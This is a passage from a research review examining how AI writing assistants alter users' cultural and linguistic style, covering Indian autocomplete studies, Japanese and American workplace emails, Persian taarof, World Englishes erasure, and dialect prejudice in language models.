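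The clearest change in style was in vocabulary, which the researchers measured by dividing the number of different words in each text by the total number of words. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans and so had a lower ratio (d = 0.41). With suggestions, their ratio rose until the gap almost disappeared, while the American ratio stayed about the same. Agarwal and colleagues offer this as an example of Westernization, but many teachers, in India and elsewhere, would call it better writing. A varied vocabulary is not an American trait just because Americans in one sample had more of it, and someone writing in a second language may have accepted the suggestions in order to find more words.

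### The Diwali essays

The case for a cultural loss is clearer in the essays themselves. One Indian writer, working without suggestions, described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and setting off crackers. Another, who had suggestions, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets", mentioned "traditional Indian breakfast items", and called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An Indian reader would hardly need to be told that the breakfast was Indian, and the phrase about happiness and warmth could describe almost any holiday. The researchers see this as a Western gaze, in which people describe their own customs as an outsider might.

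However, the assisted essay also mentions painting the house to welcome prosperity, lighting diyas (small oil lamps) and bursting fireworks, even though the researchers list firecrackers among the details missing from assisted essays. Another assisted essay, about the new year festival of Ugadi, describes a morning bath, prayers, and a special dish that the family offers to its deities before anyone eats. Different people wrote the essays in each pair, so the writer of the assisted Diwali essay might have left out Laxmi even without autocomplete. Some writers may also have deliberately explained things for outsiders because they knew the study was run from the United States.

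The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject is weaker still. Three of the 36 assisted Indians chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 unaided ones did. The share choosing Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 unaided writers to 5 of 36 assisted ones. For public figures, the paper reports that Indian choices fell from 13 of 24 (54%) to 16 of 36 (44%). But the full list in its appendix shows 23 assisted writers (64%) choosing well-known Indians such as the actor Shah Rukh Khan and the former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, which is a rise. The list contains 16 different Indian names, so the reported 16 seems to be a count of names instead of writers.

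### An Indian model

If the problem lies in where a model comes from, a model built in India should help. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested this by giving the same writing tasks to 115 Indians. Some had suggestions from Sarvam-M, which an Indian company had trained further on Indian languages. The researchers measured how similar each group's texts were to those of Indians who wrote without help:

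| Source of suggestions | Similarity to unaided Indian writing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user is Indian | 0.578 |

Sarvam-M, the Indian model, did better by a statistically significant but very small margin. It usually suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. It also suggested a barbecue when one person chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival.

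Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the style hardly changed. The model still offered phrases such as "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". These phrases sound more like a restaurant menu than like an American describing dinner, which supports the idea of a machine style. The results also suggest that a country label can correct what a model mentions while leaving its style much the same.

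This experiment is only a partial replication. Its unaided and GPT-4o groups had 24 and 36 members, the same sizes as the Indian groups in the original, so the two experiments may share those participants. The other close follow-up, which studied notices about a model's values, also used GPT-4o. Sakai and colleagues used newer models but compared Japanese and American email, so the size of the effect on Indian writers using 2026 models is still unknown.

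### Telling writers about a model's values

A simpler remedy would be to tell people that the assistant leans toward certain values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as family, trust and religion, and put its answers in a bar chart. They then had 149 Indians and Americans each write two short texts with GPT-4o's suggestions. One group saw no chart, and another saw it at the start. The other two groups first answered the survey themselves, then one saw the same chart and the other saw the model's answers beside their own.

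Reliance was 0.36 without the chart and 0.24 among people who saw it without first answering a survey, a drop of about a third. Across all three groups that saw a chart, the average drop was 20%, but only the drop in the no-survey group was statistically significant. That group's texts were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.53 without the chart. In the two groups that answered the survey first, similarity was higher, at 0.58 and 0.60. Gao and colleagues had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best. They suggest that it may have made the model seem more like a person, and so easier to trust, or that the chart may have oversimplified people's values.

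The result needs some caution because the test counted each person's two texts as separate observations. The chart also gave little information about the suggestions people were about to see, most of which were neutral on the values in it, so it may have worked as a general reminder to think for oneself. Leave requests stayed vague in every group, and only 16% gave a specific reason for the absence. The researchers did not measure whether the chart made Indian texts less American, so a drop in reliance on suggestions is not yet evidence that such notices preserve anyone's norms.

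The experiment confirms that Indians use suggestions more, though the direction of the difference seems more reliable than its size. Across all four groups, reliance was 0.44 for Indians and 0.18 for Americans. Among people who saw no chart, Indian reliance was 0.51, close to the original figure, but American reliance was 0.22, about half what Agarwal and colleagues had found.

Warnings were less effective in two larger experiments on opinions, which had 2,582 participants in total. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people wrote about public issues with a deliberately biased assistant. Their views moved in the direction of the bias, and a warning before or after the task did not prevent this. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, views moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among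 people who accepted no suggestions. The findings are compatible, since a person can write more of their own words and still be swayed by the suggestions. But if manners shift in the same way as opinions, rejecting a suggestion will not fully protect a writer from its influence.

### The "AI colonialism" argument

Agarwal and colleagues call their results concrete evidence of AI colonialism. They draw on the idea of neocolonialism, in which Western nations control former colonies indirectly, through economic, cultural or technological power. In their account, technology companies pay workers in poorer countries very little to label data, and build products around Western norms. These products change how people describe their own culture, even though users approve every phrase. Because writing affects thinking, people may come to see their culture from a foreign perspective, or as inferior.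 The resulting texts then help train the next models, which makes the bias harder to remove.

The experiment addresses only one step of this argument, the change in how people write. It found a modest shift over four short texts but did not measure whether the shift lasted or whether participants thought less of their own culture afterwards.

Critics could also object that it would be paternalistic to protect adults from phrases they chose to use. Nobody made the participants accept suggestions. They ignored most of them, usually wrote about the festival they wanted to, and finished sooner. This is a serious objection, but people can choose a phrase without choosing the norm it reflects. Participants who received suggestions accepted between five and six per text on average, each harmless alone, and may not have noticed the combined effect. In the experiments on opinions, about three-quarters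 of the people who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

The word "colonialism" fits less well if the norm is more a machine style than an American one. In that case, American writers also lose some of their variety, and people in either country who want quick, inoffensive prose benefit. But the charge of colonialism is stronger when it concerns who has the power to change the default. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, is a further-trained version of a model from Mistral, a French company. *Fluent but Foreign* reports that almost every Indian model it examined relied on instruction data that developers had translated from English, or that was tiny compared with the Western text used to train the original model. Even an Indian company that wants an Indian default may therefore struggle to produce one, whether or not anyone in the West intends this.

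Agarwal and colleagues propose that assistants ask users for a personal profile or samples of their writing. The trial with Sarvam-M suggests that a profile that gives only the user's nationality would help little. Samples might help more, because they show how a particular person writes, but none of these experiments tested them. For a leave request, the most useful samples would probably be the writer's earlier emails to the same boss.

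## Workplace email in Japan and the United States

The autocomplete experiment in India did not show whether an assistant's suggestions make people more or less deferential to a boss. Sakai and colleagues had Japanese and American employees write emails to a supervisor, each in their own language, and offered them drafts in two contrasting styles.

### High-context and low-context communication

The researchers call the two styles high-context and low-context, terms that the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall introduced in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, people rely on what they already share, so "very little is in the coded, explicit, transmitted part of the message". In low-context communication, most of the meaning is in the words. Someone who wants a window open might remark that the room is warm and expect others to understand, which is high-context, or ask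 them to open it, which is low-context. Hall applied the terms to whole cultures, placing Japanese, Chinese and American Indian cultures at the high end and American, German and Scandinavian ones at the low end.

This ranking is influential but poorly supported. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the research that classifies countries this way and concluded that most of it relies on "seemingly less-than-adequate evidence" and that its findings often conflict. Oliver (2016), in *From Class to Culture*, objects that Hall treats each nation as uniform. The British sociolinguist Basil Bernstein had drawn a very similar distinction more than a decade earlier, but used it to describe social classes and settings within one society. Hall's version barely covers class, region or gender, although he did note that Japanese people sometimes switch to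 a pointedly low-context style.

In *'High-context' small cultures everywhere*, Holliday considers the label "high-context" ideological because it presents people outside the West as bound by tradition and contrasts them with a flattering picture of Westerners. Hall's own picture of the West was less flattering: he associated low-context communication with "highly individualized, somewhat alienated, fragmented cultures".

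Indirectness is also different from politeness. In *Indirectness and politeness in requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for both. Both groups rated conventional indirect requests, such as "can you open the window?", as the most polite, and direct requests as impolite. They rated hints as by far the most indirect (7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, compared with 3.0 and 2.7 for conventional requests), but less polite than the conventional ones. Blum-Kulka suggests that hints burden hearers by making them work out what the speaker wants. Israelis rated hints as less polite than Americans did, perhaps because Hebrew speakers particularly value straight talk. An assistant that makes a request vaguer may therefore make it less polite, and how much less depends on the reader.

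### Japanese politeness and social position

In Brown and Levinson's formula, people soften a message because it threatens someone's face. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that Japanese speakers have to mark their relationship with the listener even when they threaten nobody. Pizziconi discusses Matsumoto's best-known example sentence, "Today is Saturday", in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*. It can end in *da* (plain), *desu* (polite) or *degozaimasu* (very formal), depending on who is listening. Matsumoto argued that Japanese people care less about their own territory than about their position relative to others in the group.

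Sachiko Ide made a related distinction between discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese) and volition. Discernment means using the forms that convention requires for people's ranks and roles. Volition means choosing a strategy, such as a joke or a show of agreement, to get a message accepted. Ide and colleagues held that discernment matters more in Japanese and volition more in American English.

Pizziconi accepts that honorifics appear in harmless sentences, but argues that Japanese speakers also soften impositions and care about both kinds of face. On this view, cultures differ in what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to face. The linguist Usami replied to Matsumoto that Brown and Levinson's formula already covers the Saturday example, because a more powerful listener raises P and so calls for a politer form. Haugh (2005) points out in *The importance of "place" in Japanese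 politeness* that this doesn't explain why naming the day of the week would threaten anyone's face.

Haugh also thinks Ide's rules are too rigid, since people's use of honorifics varies widely. He proposes that Japanese politeness depends on a person's "place": the group they belong to and where they stand in relation to others. For example, a secretary will often use humble forms about the boss when an outsider calls, because the boss then counts as part of the secretary's own group.

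Whichever account is right, an assistant writing in Japanese has to choose a level of formality for nearly every sentence, even if it knows nothing about the relationship between writer and reader. English grammar doesn't require this choice. Sam's "I need Thursday and Friday off" could go to a friend or a manager without any change in grammar.

### The experiment

Sakai and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data and analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. Each person imagined a supervisor they had worked with for several years and wrote that supervisor three emails. They asked for leave at short notice in one, disagreed with a plan to change how the team collected data in another, and refused a new project in the third. Everyone wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could click a button to get a ready-made draft, high-context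 for one email and low-context for the other. They could edit the draft or ignore it. The researchers varied which email came first and which type of draft went with which request.

They then counted markers of two kinds. Markers of indirectness included hedges and unstated refusals. Markers that soften an imposition included apologies, thanks, and stock phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well". The score for an email was

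score = 100 × (indirectness markers + softening markers) / number of words

An email of 120 words with 12 markers scores 10.

Without AI, Japanese emails scored significantly higher than American ones (p < 0.001). The difference came mainly from apologies, polite forms of request, and intensifiers such as "sincerely". All of these soften an imposition, so the result is stronger evidence of a difference in deference than of the difference in unstated meaning that Hall described. The high-context draft of the leave request contains five apologies, which makes it a poor example of leaving things unsaid.

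The drafts changed the scores as follows, compared with each person's unaided email:

| | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |
| Everyone | −2.09 | +2.60 |

Drafts in the style associated with the writer's own country barely changed the score, while mismatched drafts changed it a lot.

The emails about data collection show this kind of change. One American, writing alone, told the supervisor, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another American, who had the high-context draft, began with "Thank you for your hard work", which reads like a literal translation of a stock Japanese greeting, then apologized for the inconvenience and asked, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?" Different people wrote these emails, because nobody wrote about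 the same problem twice. The second writer also kept these phrases word for word from the draft, so the pair mainly shows how far the draft was from one American's way of writing.

### Whether cultural mismatch adds anything

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. But people kept most of every draft, and this alone could produce the pattern. The figures below are AI reliance, which the researchers measured in words:

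| | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| American writers | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Suppose a person's own emails score B, a draft scores D, and the person keeps a share k of it. If the words they add contain markers at their usual rate, then

change in score = k(D − B)

Take a draft that scores 6 and two writers who each keep 90% of it (the numbers are invented for illustration):

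| Usual score | Score of the finished email | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1 | −0.9 |
| 12 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.6 | −5.4 |

Both writers treated the draft in the same way, but the second writer's score changes six times as much. A draft can change the scores of people from another culture more simply because it is further from what they usually write, even if it has no special influence over them.

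The experiment's statistics fit this explanation. For each extra marker in a person's unaided score, the change after a draft was 0.93 lower. Under the formula, this figure should equal the share of the draft that people kept, which averaged about 0.91. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose first email was unusually apologetic would probably have written a more ordinary second one even without the draft.

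The researchers also describe the mismatched shifts as 10 to 16 times larger than the matched ones. These ratios mostly reflect how close the matched drafts happened to be to people's habits. If the high-context draft had changed Japanese scores by 0.10 instead of 0.23, the ratio would have been 37, even with the same effect from the low-context draft.

A better test would give people two drafts equally far from their own style, one more deferential and one less. If culture mattered in itself, Japanese writers would resist the two drafts to different degrees. They may resist the less deferential one slightly more, since they kept 87% of the low-context draft and 90% of the high-context one. Americans kept almost the same share of both. So if mismatched drafts have a special influence, it isn't because people keep more of the wording.

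The result shows that few people used their edits to restore their usual deference. An email that keeps 87% of a draft has 13 new words in every 100, enough to add "I'm sorry to trouble you when you are so busy". Japanese writers could have restored much of the missing deference without rewriting the email, but their deference scores stayed well below those of the emails they wrote unaided.

The researchers don't know whether people missed the mismatch or noticed it and didn't mind. Afterwards, 49% of Japanese participants said the high-context draft felt more natural or appropriate, 19% preferred the low-context one, and 23% found them equally natural. Only 30% of Americans preferred the low-context draft, while 22% preferred the high-context one and 40% found them equally natural. Many of the Americans do not seem to have minded the extra deference.

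However, the analysis included only people who had generated both drafts, which excluded 3 of 89 Japanese participants and 50 of 139 Americans. One American who used neither draft said that writing unaided "feels more genuine". Including people who preferred to write without AI would presumably have made the average American shift smaller.

The experiment also shows that drafts can change the style of people in a rich country writing in their own language. Americans moved at least as far towards the high-context draft as Japanese writers did towards the low-context one. This suggests that much of a draft's influence comes from the convenience of a finished text, whichever country's norms it follows.

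### How far the results apply to ordinary email

The shifts would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues generated 54 drafts and picked the most contrasting pairs. All three low-context drafts came from English prompts and all three high-context drafts from Japanese prompts, so Japanese participants edited translations of drafts that a model had written in English, and Americans edited translations from Japanese. Someone who asks for an email in their own language would rarely receive such a translation.

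The fixed order is a smaller problem. Because the task without AI always came first, practice or fatigue could have affected the later emails. But neither would make scores rise with one draft and fall with the other, so the order can't explain the main pattern, though it could account for changes as small as 0.23.

Translation matters more, because the researchers translated the Japanese emails into English to score both groups in the same way, and all three Japanese versions of "Today is Saturday" have the same English translation. The bilingual coder checked the Japanese originals, but none of the 20 types of marker covers verb endings as such. The score may therefore miss the part of Japanese politeness that Matsumoto and Ide consider most important. A Japanese email with few apologies could still use respectful verb forms throughout, and a supervisor might find it acceptable.

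The experiment didn't measure how supervisors react to the emails. Participants wrote to an imagined boss and sent nothing. The experiment is good evidence that drafts change how people write to a boss, but it can't show that the changes damage working relationships.

### What models write by default

The 54 drafts give a better idea of what people would get without any selection. These are the average scores:

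| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

The choice of model can matter more than the language. GPT-5.5 used fewer markers in Japanese than Claude did in English.

When the draft matched participants' culture, their emails shifted little from their usual style, even though they kept about nine tenths of the draft. The low-context drafts must therefore have been close to the Americans' usual style, and the high-context drafts close to the Japanese participants' style. These were the lowest- and highest-context of the six drafts for each scenario, so the other four would tend to make an American's email more deferential and a Japanese person's less so. This inference rests on three scenarios, but it suggests that default drafts may pull the two groups towards a middle style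 that neither would choose.

Zhao and Hawkins provide separate evidence of excess deference in English. The models they studied hedged more than people did when praising good performances. Across all 1,248 pieces of feedback, models and people differed in their politeness strategies by a statistically significant but small amount (a divergence of 0.023, where 0 means identical). They differed at least five times as much in word choice.

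Zhao and Hawkins also gave models a multiple-choice task that psychologists had earlier given to people. When the speaker's goal was purely to inform, people often chose a plain "It was bad", but the models sometimes still softened the criticism. Defaults again differed between models. Without a stated goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when the goal was to inform (a correlation of 0.99), whereas Llama 3.3's answers were closest to those it gave when the goal was to be both informative and kind (0.80). Feedback on a friend's cake or concert differs from a request to a boss, and the study did not compare cultures, so it can't show whose norm the extra hedging follows.

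With Persian taarof, models err in the other direction, by being too direct. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenes. In 70% of them, custom requires taarof. For example, an employee in Iran whose boss offers coffee should first decline. In the rest, taarof would be out of place, as when a colleague has brought a special tea from home and would find a refusal disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply followed custom, and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

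| Who replied | Correct where custom requires taarof | Correct where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Five LLMs | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| People of Iranian heritage | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models responded much as polite foreigners would, and did worst with requests and compliments, where Persian custom calls for indirectness and modesty. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text, got only 40.7% of the taarof scenes right, slightly less than Llama 3 itself. As with Sarvam-M in India, training on a local language did not by itself teach a model local manners.

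However, Llama 3 already contained some of the knowledge. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on a test set from 37.2% to 57.6%, and preference training raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' level. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. The human groups had only 11 members each, so their percentages are rough.

A model can be too deferential by one culture's standards and too direct by another's. If a user asks for a "more polite" draft, the model will probably add hedges and apologies, which won't help if politeness requires declining an offer, such as coffee.

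### When writer and reader have different norms

None of these experiments had people write to a real reader from another culture. Suppose Haruka, who works in Osaka, writes in English to an American manager to ask for two days off, and apologizes five times. A Japanese supervisor might find the apologies normal, but the American may wonder whether Haruka is in trouble or fears the team's leave policy.

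The argument for using the reader's norm is that it prevents misunderstandings. In one of the taarof scenes, a host presses chocolate on a guest and says, "I won't take no for an answer." By Iranian custom, this is hospitality, and the guest should accept. One non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" An assistant that translated the host's phrase literally would mislead the guest about what the host meant.

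But readers can also learn a writer's habits. A manager who has received ten emails from Haruka will know that five apologies are normal and that a message with none means something is wrong. If an assistant quietly Americanizes every email, the manager won't learn this and will first encounter the difference on a video call. Applying the reader's norms also tends to make the person with less power do the adapting. Haruka has good reason to worry about how the manager will react, but the manager may never think to ask an assistant how a blunt reply will sound in Osaka.

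The assistant would also have to guess the reader's norm, and nationality is a poor guide to it. About one in five of the native Persian speakers' replies broke the custom the taarof scenes tested, and more than a fifth of the American employees found the high-context draft more natural. An assistant that wrote a direct email to every American and an apologetic one to every Japanese person would repeat Hall's mistake of treating nations as uniform.

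Sakai and colleagues suggest that showing a superior too little deference is risky in Japan, while showing too much does little harm in the United States. If so, an assistant that is unsure about a Japanese reader should leave an apology in the email. The claim about American readers is less certain, since Zhao and Hawkins warn that excessive hedging can make the writer seem detached.

The writer should usually decide, since Haruka knows this manager and the assistant doesn't. But to choose well, Haruka needs to know how the email may come across. An assistant could keep all five apologies in the translation and add a note that some American readers would take them as a sign of serious trouble. Haruka could then cut three, or keep them all because this manager already knows not to read them that way. Gohari Sadr and colleagues likewise want users to control how a system adapts, instead of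 having it guess from their background.

This solution works only if people read the notes, and employees who submit nine tenths of a draft unchanged may not. An employer with staff in both countries could help by adopting a convention for its English emails, for instance that requests go in the first line and that nobody needs to apologize for taking leave. Under a shared convention, the manager would have to adapt as well as Haruka.

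## Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English made "more professional"

Assistants can also hinder communication between people who share a variety of English. Suppose Meera, who works in Pune, sends an invoice to a colleague in accounts and ends with "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest." In Indian business English, this is a courteous way to ask for action and a reply. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives a typical LLM version: "Please complete the task and respond promptly." Meera's colleague would have understood the original and may find the new version a little curt.

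### What "kindly" and "the needful" do

"Do the needful" leaves the reader to decide what needs doing, which can be tactful when the reader is senior to the writer or knows the job better. This old British phrase survives in Indian English. *Do the Needful*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, cites Oxford English Dictionary examples from 1681 to 1992. Some of the blog's British readers now hear the phrase as joking or evasive, while a columnist in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, calls it polite, open and clear. In *Is "Do the Needful" Correct?*, Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant, suggests an alternative if the phrase seems vague or the audience won't know it. This advice is sensible, but an assistant seldom knows who the audience is.

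The effect of "kindly" also depends on the reader. Buregeya and Otiso report in *KINDLY as a polite request mitigator and more in Kenyan English usage* that Kenyans often soften requests with it, sometimes alongside "please", and that this use is rare in standard English. In Britain, a neighbour who asks "Will you kindly move your car?" may well be angry.

Linguists use the term World Englishes for established varieties such as Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Braj Kachru, a founder of the field, used the term Inner Circle for countries such as Britain and the United States, where most people grow up speaking English. His Outer Circle includes countries such as India and Singapore, where English has long been in use alongside other languages.

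Outer Circle varieties also differ from one another. Yamuna Kachru (1998), in *Culture and Speech Acts*, asked students in Delhi and Singapore what they would say in nine situations that called for a request, and analysed answers from 40 Indians and 72 Singaporeans. Both groups mostly phrased requests as questions like "could you". But Indians made direct requests 29% of the time, compared with 8% for Singaporeans, who hinted about twice as often as Indians (17% against 8%). Kachru adds that directness isn't always impolite. An assistant with a single "Asian" setting that made every request less direct would therefore not reliably suit either group.

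### Whether one variety is simply correct

The linguists James and Lesley Milroy argued that standard languages arise from political and economic power rather than natural evolution. Rosina Lippi-Green called the belief that one variety is inherently superior the "myth of the standard language". Both arguments challenge the view, which many people would take, that the assistant merely corrected Meera's English. Ugwuanyi's (2026) *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* applies this critique to LLMs. The models' training text contains too much formal Inner Circle English, common tests reward a narrow kind of American English, and developers tell raters to value correctness and consistency, which in practice favours the standard.

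The critique implies that a form is not a mistake in a variety of English if educated speakers of that variety regularly use and accept it. Typing "teh" is still a mistake in Indian English too. Some forms are hard to classify. Navneet and colleagues count "discuss about" as a feature of World Englishes, but many teachers in those countries would probably correct it.

The critique also concerns where the standard got its authority, and leaves open whether a shared standard is useful. A Nigerian exporter who writes to customers in Poland, Brazil and Korea needs words that all of them learned at school. They probably didn't learn "prepone", Indian English for moving a meeting to an earlier time, or "chope", Singaporean English for reserving a seat. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the sociolinguist Iker Erdocia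 says AI tools can particularly help early-career and multilingual researchers meet journals' expectations, though he is agnostic about claims that the tools democratize publishing.

### How much the models removed

Navneet and colleagues tried to measure what LLMs remove. They collected 1,490 texts from emails, social media and news: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and, for comparison, 539 in American. They also listed 108 markers of the three non-American varieties, covering vocabulary, grammar and politeness. The politeness markers included "kindly", "respected sir" and the Singaporean particle "lah", which adjusts how forceful a remark sounds.

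Five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text under three instructions. The first asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, the second for better clarity and grammar, and the third for better clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". This produced 22,350 rewrites. For each one the researchers calculated

erasure = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) / markers in the original

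"Kindly do the needful and revert back" has three markers. If only "revert back" survives, erasure is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67.

These are the markers that disappeared under the "professional" instruction, across all five models:

| Type of marker | Example | Erased |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" became "Hello" | 708 of 990 (71.5%) |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" became "discuss" | 467 of 830 (56.3%) |
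| Vocabulary | "Revert back" became "respond" | 482 of 1,300 (37.1%) |
| All | | 1,657 of 3,120 (53.1%) |

Navneet and colleagues suggest that politeness markers are lost most often because a model can drop them without changing the literal meaning. The instruction probably contributed, since asking for a more professional text largely means asking for a change in tone. The count also gives every loss the same weight, so replacing "kindly" with "please" scores the same as removing the politeness altogether.

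The writer would want some of these features removed. Many Singaporeans who use "lah" with friends would leave it out of a letter to a client, so a model that removes it from professional text may be following a Singaporean norm. "Kindly" is different because it is already part of formal Indian English.

#### Ten percent or fifty-three

Navneet and colleagues report an average erasure of 10% as their main result, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% in the table. The 10% is an average across all three instructions, but the average for the "professional" instruction alone is still only 11.6%.

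The rest of the gap probably comes from texts that had no markers. The researchers say they chose only texts with at least one marker and left the American ones out of the erasure score. But they found only 624 markers, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none, and their results list all 1,490 texts for every model. If texts without markers counted as zero erasure, the figures would be consistent. For example, if 22% of the texts had markers and lost 53% of them, the average would be 0.22 × 0.53, or about 12%. The higher figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to a phrase like Meera's.

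A second oddity, harder to explain, is that under the "professional" instruction, the more a model erased, the better it preserved the original meaning. This held across all five models, even though a light edit would be expected to erase little and preserve the meaning well. The researchers measured preservation of meaning by the cosine similarity between each text and its rewrite. Mistral-7B erased the most (20.5%) and had the highest similarity (0.86), while Qwen3-8B erased the least (3.5%) and had the lowest (0.59).

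Navneet and colleagues think Qwen3 may have learned from more varieties of English. Another possible explanation is that its outputs included the reasoning it can write before answering, which often quotes the request. If the researchers scored this reasoning along with the answer, a quoted "kindly" would count as preserved and the similarity would fall. They do not say whether they removed the reasoning, so the result is a poor reason to choose Qwen3 to preserve Indian English.

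They also conclude that writers don't have to give up identity for clarity, because erasure and similarity were almost unrelated across the rewrites. But many of the texts had no markers to lose, so the two measures could hardly have been closely related. Similarity also measures how close a rewrite is to the original, not how clear it is. A model that returned "do the needful" unchanged would score a perfect 1 even if the reader in Poland didn't understand it.

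### Asking the model to keep the writer's English

The instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced erasure by 29% compared with the "professional" one. Texts without markers don't distort this comparison, since both instructions were applied to the same texts. The instruction that asked only for clarity and grammar reduced erasure by 19%, so much of the gain came from dropping the word "professional", which a writer can do without knowing anything about World Englishes. If the 29% reduction applied evenly to the markers in the table, the models would still have removed about 38% of them.

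Some of the wording that survived no longer served its original purpose, which the researchers call false preservation. A model may keep "kindly" but change the surrounding sentences so that the word becomes a generic courtesy instead of a sign of respect to a superior. In Mistral's rewrites, such cases rose from 8% under the "professional" instruction to 23% under the preserving one.

People who use "kindly" are best placed to judge whether it has lost its force, but no speakers of the three varieties judged the rewrites. The researchers instead used a word-matching program and another LLM, which they acknowledge can't replace speakers' experience. The study therefore gives good evidence that small open models often remove these phrases, but little about how much their users would mind. The researchers did not test the larger commercial models that most people use.

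If a writer asks for a variety of English by name, the model may exaggerate it. Maria Kuteeva, one of the linguists in the discussion by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, had ChatGPT-4 rewrite the abstract of an academic article in Nigerian English. The result was full of Nigerian Pidgin, including the phrase "dem no sabi local matter". Pidgin is a widely spoken language in Nigeria, but Nigerian academics do not write journal articles in it. Christian Mair reports similar results for Jamaican English, and found that the models could not keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

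Leaving a writer's own phrases alone should be easier than imitating a variety of English. In a small trial on 200 texts, Navneet and colleagues tagged the markers and constrained the model to copy them, which reduced erasure by 47% and hardly changed the similarity score. An assistant could offer this as a "keep my phrasing" button, which would also remove the need to guess the writer's nationality.

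### What standard English is worth to a jobseeker

The strongest evidence that correcting jobseekers' English helps them get hired comes from a field experiment that predates LLM assistants. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in June and July 2021. Over 80% of those in the main analysis lived in countries where English is not the native language. A randomly chosen half wrote their profiles with a tool that underlined errors and suggested corrections.

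About 3.1% of people without the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.3% of those who had it. That is an 8% increase, or roughly one extra person hired for every 400 offered the tool. Employers were equally satisfied with both groups afterwards, giving each an average rating of 8.84 out of 10. The researchers conclude that better writing helped employers see what applicants could do. If it had merely disguised weak applicants, employers should have been disappointed.

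The experiment supports correcting errors more than replacing Indian English with American English, because employers in this market seem to have minded mistakes more than ornate English. The tool reduced misspellings, confused words and similar faults, but profiles written with it contained slightly more of what a grammar checker classifies as style errors, often flowery wording. Among people without the tool, those with more of these style errors were, if anything, hired slightly more often.

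The 8% was also an advantage over people who had no such help. Van Inwegen and colleagues could not measure how many of the extra hires displaced other applicants, and the advantage may shrink once everyone has an assistant.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyses 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to 2024. More of the site's workers come from India than from any other country. An LLM scored samples of the applications for how well they were tailored to the job advertised. Before ChatGPT, an application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker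 would finish.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Real employers might find other ways to judge applicants, such as paid trials.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Correct spelling helps an employer read about an applicant's experience, even when every applicant's spelling is correct. A tailored letter was valuable partly because it took effort to write, and an assistant removes that effort. Standard English probably helps a writer like Meera in both ways. She will still be easier to understand, but she may no longer seem more careful than other applicants.

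### Prejudice in the models that read applications

The reader of an application may be an LLM. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. No text mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials they convicted these speakers and sentenced them to death more often. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and the other model trained on human feedback gave only positive descriptions, so a test that named the group would have missed the prejudice.

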